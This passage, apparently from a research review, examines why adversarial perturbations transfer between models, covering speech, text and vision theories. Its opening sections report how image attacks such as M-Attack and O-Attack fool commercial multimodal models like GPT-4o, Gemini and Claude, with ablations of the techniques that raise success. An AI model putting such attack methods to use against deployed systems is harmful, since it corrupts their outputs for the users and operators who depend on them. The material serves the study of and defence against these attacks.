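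Averaging over several crops per step seems to help further. O-Attack's average score over the six models was 71.7% with three crops and 81.4% with ten, but using ten took nearly three times as long. The exact gain is uncertain because the scores for settings with fewer crops are all whole percentages, so they probably come from only 100 images.

Using several surrogates helped too, and which surrogate mattered most depended on the target:

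| Surrogates for M-Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three CLIP encoders | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without the largest | 66% | 39% | 17% |
| Without the one with the coarsest patches | 91% | 81% | 3% |

Li and colleagues suggest that Claude relies more on overall structure, which an encoder with coarse patches captures, while the other two rely more on detail. Alternatively, Claude's encoder may happen to resemble that surrogate. Nobody outside the company can check this, but testing more encoders with coarse patches would show whether patch size is the reason. Adding surrogates also has diminishing returns. O-Attack averaged 60.0% with one encoder and 81.4% with three, and a fourth added less than 1 point.

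O-Attack also matches several of the surrogate's late layers instead of only the last. This raised the average from 60.7% to 71.2% without random dropout, the attack's other main addition. Adding dropout raised it to 81.4%. Dropout switches off random parts of the surrogate, so each step of the attack uses a slightly different model. Both improvements fit the laboratory results, where a network's last layer was a poor target and variety reduced overfitting.

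Momentum is the main factor that didn't carry over to deployed systems. Adding it to M-Attack changed success from 95% to 93% on GPT-4o, from 78% to 91% on Gemini and from 29% to 20% on Claude, even though it made the perturbations about 28% larger in L2. Over 300 steps, the random crops may already provide most of the benefit that momentum gives in a short attack.

More reasoning by the target didn't help either. O-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 64% of the time with reasoning switched off and 70% with high effort, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues point out that such models reason in text, after the image encoder has processed the image. If the encoder mistakes a motorboat for a sheep, further reasoning won't correct the error.

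Questions with known answers can measure an attack's effect without relying on similarity ratings. Six commercial models scored 60.7% on questions about clean pictures and 16.1% after O-Attack. The drop confirms that the damage is large, and the test includes the clean baseline that many transfer studies lack.

### Why speech recognition is different

Targeted audio perturbations almost never transfer between realistic speech recognisers, even when researchers train both the same way. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the reason by changing one part of the system at a time.

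A typical speech recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. A fixed formula, the MFCC, summarises the frequencies in each frame. A recurrent neural network (RNN), which carries information from one frame to the next, then assigns a character to each frame. The system merges repeated characters, so "ccaatt" becomes "cat".

Abdullah and colleagues first tried DeepSpeech, a realistic speech recogniser with millions of weights, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They then built a much smaller system that recognised the spoken digits one to nine, trained five copies with identical settings, and attacked each copy to make it output every wrong digit. The attack penalised large perturbations but set no fixed limit on their size.

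| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| RNN replaced by a convolutional layer | 88% |
| MFCC replaced by trainable layers | 60% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Images of digits instead of audio | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

The form of the output had the largest effect. To transfer, a perturbation must make the target model output the intended character in nearly every frame. If each frame independently had a 95% chance of being correct, all 20 frames of a short word would be correct only 36% of the time. The frames aren't independent, and some mistakes disappear when repeated characters are merged, but the requirement is still much stricter than changing a single label.

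Longer phrases are harder to transfer. If single words transfer 42% of the time, independently of one another, a four-word phrase would transfer about 3% of the time.

The MFCC step discards much of the fine detail in the sound. Abdullah and colleagues argue that this regularises the network's input, which leaves fewer quirks for an attack to exploit. Their explanation for the RNN is less developed. Replacing the RNN more than doubled the transfer rate with about the same number of weights, so network size can't be the cause, but the experiment doesn't identify what is.

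Audio itself isn't the obstacle, since images transferred *less* well through the same system. (The researchers had to flatten each image into a single row of pixels, which separates neighbouring pixels and may have made the task unnatural.)

It is less certain that these six properties explain the failures in real recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues say they do, but changing the properties in DeepSpeech didn't restore any transfer. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the model and its training data. If they are right, these factors matter at least as much as the six properties.

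Attacks on multimodal models transfer better than attacks on speech recognition, although both kinds of model produce sequences of words. This is partly because the standard of success is lower. A description of a picture needs only to have roughly the intended subject, while a speech attack has to produce the exact words. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 95% to 13% under the strictest keyword test.

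### Text as input

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel brightness can. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient usually doesn't lead to the numbers for another token, so the attacker has to switch to a token from the list. The linear approximation may be poor over that distance.

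The usual measures of perturbation size don't apply directly to text either. The nearest equivalent to ε is a limit on how many tokens may change, and changing even one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attackers can assume that a small change to an image leaves it looking the same to a person, but after changing text they have to check that the right answer is still the same. Two models may also divide the same text into different tokens, so changing one token on the surrogate may change several on the target.

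The more general ideas should still apply to text. A search that uses one surrogate can overfit to it, and using several should reduce that risk. Targeted attacks should remain harder than untargeted ones, especially if they require an exact sequence of words. The Android malware experiment by Demontis and colleagues gives some evidence that the general ideas carry over to discrete inputs such as text, because gradient alignment still predicted transfer there, though less well than for images of digits. The relation could be weaker still for text, because language is much more complex than the yes-or-no features of an app.

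## What do these results say about why different models share weaknesses?

A perturbation transfers when the surrogate's and target's gradients partly align, but that doesn't explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The models' decision boundaries may lie close together, the models may learn the same fragile patterns from the data, the geometry of the data may make some shared weaknesses unavoidable, or networks may compress information internally in similar ways. Several of these could be true at once.

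### Nearby decision boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many perpendicular directions fool a model at a given image. The loss gradient gives the best direction, but a direction only partly aligned with it may also work. Suppose each direction must have at least a fraction α of the gradient direction's effect. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so the largest possible number of directions is

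$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}$$

where d is the number of input values. For α = 0.2, there are up to 25 directions, each with a fifth of the full effect. The researchers constructed such a set for several values of α and kept the one with the most successful perturbations.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that on MNIST digits, with an L2 limit of 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled a small fully connected network. About 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random perturbations from the space these directions span fooled the small network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time.

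The figure of 25 is specific to that pair of networks. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 directions on the surrogate and 2 on the target. The count also depends on the limit on perturbation size. If a linear model's boundary is a distance m away, a perturbation of size ε crosses it when its cosine with the gradient is at least m/ε, which allows about (ε/m)² mutually perpendicular directions. Doubling the limit quadruples the count even if the model stays the same. The share of directions that transfer is more informative. It was 56% for the fully connected pair and 15% for the convolutional pair.

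Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must move in a given direction to reach each model's decision boundary, where the model changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. This held for adversarial directions, random directions and directions towards images of another class. In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary was within 0.32 of it. If the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which is still small compared with the limit of 5.

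These measurements explain why perturbations that go well past the surrogate's boundary transfer better than ones that barely cross it. But saying that two models' boundaries lie close together in the direction of an attack is almost the same as saying that the attack transfers, and it doesn't explain why the boundaries are close.

Different models may share weaknesses partly because of the data. In a test on images of 3s and 7s, Tramèr and colleagues moved each image towards the other class, parallel to the line between the two class averages, without using any model's gradient. A perturbation of size 4 left the digits easy for people to recognise but cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

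They also built a case where transfer fails. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel carries any information by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two. Both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations no longer transferred in either direction, whereas the transfer rate on the unaltered digits had been above 60%. So two models can be accurate, fragile and trained on the same images without sharing a weakness, if they rely on different information.

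### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile but useful patterns. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

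$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful under the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

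Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a set of photographs.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier assign the image to the new class.
4. Relabel the image to match. A picture of a dog, with some faint noise, might now have the label "frog".
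5. Train a new classifier from scratch on only these images.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that learned only from the visible objects would label every dog a frog and get almost every test image wrong. Yet the new classifier reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps classify natural images.

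This is the best evidence that perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. If two models learn similar patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction by training five network designs on images perturbed with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also more easily fooled by perturbations made with the ResNet-50, but five is a small sample.

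*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the experiment, suggests instead that the new classifier may simply be copying the original one, a process known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues point out in response that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be recovering the old one's weights. It could only be copying the old network's features, which is what they propose.

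The patterns may also depend on how networks learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, and that perturbations transfer poorly between networks trained by different methods. This is a serious objection to treating the features as a property of the data alone, and it suggests that shared training methods partly explain shared weaknesses.

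### Perturbations made not to transfer

Some perturbations seem to exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for images that one network f assigns to a wrong class t while ten other networks still give the correct answer y. The attack minimises

$$L(f(x),t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x),y)$$

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Nakkiran tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. These are the results at a budget of 8/255:

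| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on f | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on the new network, same wrong class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelling, on the correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelling, on the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The perturbations that didn't transfer also taught a new network almost nothing about the correct labels. Instead, it learned to associate the visible objects with the shifted labels.

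Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features. They take the result as support for their view, since the perturbations that lack learnable features are also the ones that don't transfer. But the tests for learnable features and for transfer aren't very independent, because both depend on whether other networks respond to the perturbation, and the attack was designed so that they wouldn't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

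Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, one can write a fragile function that agrees with it on all natural data, so every data set has non-robust features by this definition. To show that fragility can come from training alone, Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. The network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image.

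### The same mistake or a different one?

If perturbations contain features of a particular wrong class, two models should tend to make the *same* mistake. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this on three ten-class image datasets in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023). They used only images that both models classified correctly and perturbations that fooled the surrogate.

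When the target was fooled, it usually predicted the same wrong class as the surrogate. With nine wrong classes, unrelated mistakes would match about 11% of the time if every class were equally likely. The share of matching mistakes correlated with the share of all mistakes at above 0.99, but a high correlation is expected because matching mistakes made up most of the total.

Even very similar models often made different mistakes on the same image. In a one-step targeted attack on STL-10, two networks with the same design and starting weights made different mistakes on about 20% of images. Larger perturbations increased the number of identical mistakes but didn't reduce the number of different ones.

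Waseda and colleagues attribute models' different mistakes on the same perturbed image to the weight each model gives to each feature. A perturbed image of a cat might contain some non-robust features of dogs and others of frogs. A model that relies more on the dog features will classify it as a dog, while one that relies more on the frog features will classify it as a frog. They report that perturbations causing different mistakes can contain features of both wrong classes.

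This extension makes the feature account harder to refute, because it is now consistent with either kind of mistake. A stronger test would measure how much each model relies on the dog and frog features, then use those measurements to predict its outputs on new perturbed images.

### The geometry of the data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that under certain conditions any two accurate classifiers share adversarial perturbations, whatever their design. They assume that:

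- A generator g produces each image from a list z of d independent, normally distributed numbers.
- The generator is smooth, so that a small change in z causes only a small change in the image: ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖), where ω is an increasing function.
- The two classifiers, f and h, disagree on at most a share δ of images.
- The share of images that f puts in any one class, plus δ, is at most one half.

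The probability that one perturbation v of size at most η changes both classifiers' answers is then at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

Suppose the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that ω⁻¹(η) = η/L. For η = 2L, the bound is 83% minus 2δ. If each classifier is wrong on at most 2.5% of images, they disagree on at most 5%, so δ is at most 5% and at least 73% of images have a shared perturbation. If L = 1, d = 10,000 and the images are scaled to a typical size of about √d, that perturbation is only 2% of the image's size.

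The reason is that, in a normal distribution with many dimensions, a region containing at most half the probability has nearly all of that probability close to its edge. The images that at least one of the two classifiers puts in class A make up at most half of all images, by the last assumption. Most of them must therefore be close to an image that *neither* classifier puts in class A.

The theorem proves that shared perturbations exist, but not that following a surrogate's gradient will find them. It also applies to people, if a person counts as an accurate classifier. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, no smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images.

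The theorem may also describe something different from the faint noise that fools image classifiers but not people. The generator could have produced the nearby image used in the argument. If both classifiers are always right about such images, then the nearby image belongs to another class, and the classifiers are right to change their answer.

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, instead look for shared weaknesses *outside* the set of natural images. They treat natural images as a thin, curved surface M inside the space of all possible images. In their two-class model, a classifier is the product of two functions. One decides the class, and the other depends only on the distance d(x, M) from the surface:

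$$\phi(x) = \frac{r - d(x,M)}{r + d(x,M)}$$

On the surface, φ is 1 and doesn't change the classifier's answer. Beyond a distance r from the surface, φ is negative and reverses the answer. If two classifiers have the same φ, their answers reverse at the same distance. Chen and Liu prove that every adversarial example then transfers, as long as the original image lies in a region where the surrogate has learned to assign a class, even a wrong one.

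This would explain why perturbations from an inaccurate surrogate can still transfer, which similar decision boundaries can't easily explain. The theory would also explain why some attacks fail. Where the surface bends sharply, moving away from one part can bring the image closer to another, so a perturbation of the allowed size may never get far enough from the surface.

The main limitation is the assumption that both models have exactly the same φ, which builds in the shared weakness. The result is also weaker for more realistic networks. When Chen and Liu approximate their classifiers with ReLU networks, they can prove only that the perturbation makes the target less confident, not that it changes the answer.

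### Compressed representations

Networks may be fragile because they represent more features than they have room for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this effect, called superposition, in very small networks. If a layer holds n values, at most n features can have perpendicular directions of their own. A network that represents more than n features must let some directions overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Write v_i for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i for its strength. The value the network reads for feature j is

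$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one natural image, but an attacker can make it large by changing many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for j by 0.5, ten times as much as raising j itself by 0.05.

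Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 internal values. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because a layer whose values vary in fewer ways would be easier to reconstruct regardless of how the network packs its features.

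Gorton and Lewis also counted the features active in the last stage of ResNet-18. Clean images activated 126 on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. If the additional features reflect interference specific to one network, they could help explain why iterative attacks such as PGD overfit to the surrogate. They didn't test whether these perturbations transfer.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested transfer directly in an artificial task. The input contains evidence for several classes, and the network must pass it through a narrow layer and name the class with the most evidence. The researchers varied how strongly the evidence for different classes occurred together, and trained networks from different random weights:

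| Pattern in the training data | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Classes independent | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 33% |
| All classes linked in a cycle | 98% |

When the classes were independent, each network could arrange its features differently, and attacks rarely transferred. Stronger correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. When the layer had as many values as there were classes, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

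The evidence is weaker for realistic image classifiers. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the intended one. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the last layer had two values but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Networks trained from different random weights had similar overlap patterns, as transfer would require, but the main experiments on these classifiers don't measure transfer.

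Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. Nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a large network without changing anything else, so how much it contributes to vulnerability there is unknown. *Toy Models of Superposition* is also tentative about superposition's role in adversarial examples in practice.

### Why attacks on inputs transfer better than attacks on representations

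Two networks can share a weakness even if their internal representations look quite different. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with a network that computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w turns that representation into an output. A second network uses a transformed representation and corrects for the change in its final weights:

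$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

The matrix Q cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of the input affects them equally. But if an attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network typically changes the second network's output by only about √(2/(πH)) times as much. For H = 512, that is 3.5%, and half the time the change is in the wrong direction.

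Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the images fooled new networks as often, or slightly less often, than the networks they were computed on. Perturbations of internal layers rarely transferred, with some exceptions in the first layer. Similarly, they found that text-based attacks on language models can transfer, while attacks on the numbers that represent the text mostly don't.

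This helps explain why Klause and Bunzel's similarity scores predicted transfer so poorly. Their measure ignores rotations but not every change that Q allows, so two networks could compute the same function and still get a low score. But the proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so it doesn't explain why separately trained networks respond alike to perturbed inputs. Real networks mostly agree on natural images, but that doesn't guarantee they agree on adversarial ones.

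### Which explanation fits the known facts?

The table compares the explanations with four findings. "Allows" means that an explanation fits a finding but would also have fit the opposite result.

| Finding | Nearby boundaries | Shared fragile features | Data geometry | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some perturbations don't transfer | Predicts | Needs separate "bugs" | Allows | Predicts, if feature arrangements differ |
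| Targeted transfer is harder | Allows | Predicts, if models weight features differently | No prediction | Allows |
| Averaging over transformations helps | Allows | Predicts | No prediction | Allows |
| Slightly robust surrogates help | Allows | Predicts | No prediction | Predicts |

**Perturbations that don't transfer.** Decision boundaries that are close in some directions can be far apart in others, and Tramèr and colleagues found many directions that fooled only the surrogate. Superposition also predicts that some perturbations won't transfer if two networks arrange some of their features differently. The feature account needs an addition to explain these cases, because a pattern that every model learns should affect every model. Nakkiran's networks had the same design and training data, so those results also count against the assumption that similar networks share exactly the same φ.

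The difficulty of targeted transfer does little to show which explanation is right, because much of it arises because only one wrong class counts as success. Targeted transfer isn't always rare, since ordinary PGD reached the chosen class 52.1% of the time between ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The feature account adds that the target model must give the chosen class's features similar weight to the source model. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem covers only whether both models' answers change, and Chen and Liu analyse the two-class case, where there is only one wrong answer.

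Averaging gradients over shifted and resized copies of an image should preserve the features that models share, because a pattern that helps to classify natural photographs has to work on objects of different sizes and in different positions. It should also remove some of the surrogate's quirks, which don't have to work under those changes. But averaging would also improve transfer if the surrogate's gradient were simply noisy, so this finding supports the feature account only weakly. A direct test would shift and resize images perturbed by Nakkiran's method and by ordinary PGD, then check which still fool the original network. If the feature account is right, the PGD images should still fool it more often.

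**Slightly robust surrogates.** The feature account predicts that light adversarial training of the surrogate improves transfer, because it should remove only the most fragile features. Springer and colleagues use the same idea to explain why transfer declines with stronger training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose. An attack that alters the robust feature would then alter the fragile part too. Superposition also predicts a benefit, because a surrogate with less interference has fewer network-specific combinations for an attack to exploit. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to a smoother loss with only a small reduction in gradient alignment, which requires neither theory.

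The feature and superposition accounts may describe parts of the same process. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. The accounts still differ on where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a feature's fragility depends on the pattern in the data and the perturbations allowed. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it.

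The artificial task with independent classes favours the superposition account, because only 5% of attacks transferred even though all the networks learned the same task from the same kind of data. For photographs, the relabelling experiment favours the feature account, because it shows that perturbations contain patterns that help to classify natural images. Researchers could compare the two accounts on photographs by training networks with last layers of different widths on the same images, then running the transfer and relabelling tests on each. If narrowing the layer changed how well perturbations transferred but not how much a new network could learn from them, shared features alone couldn't explain transfer.
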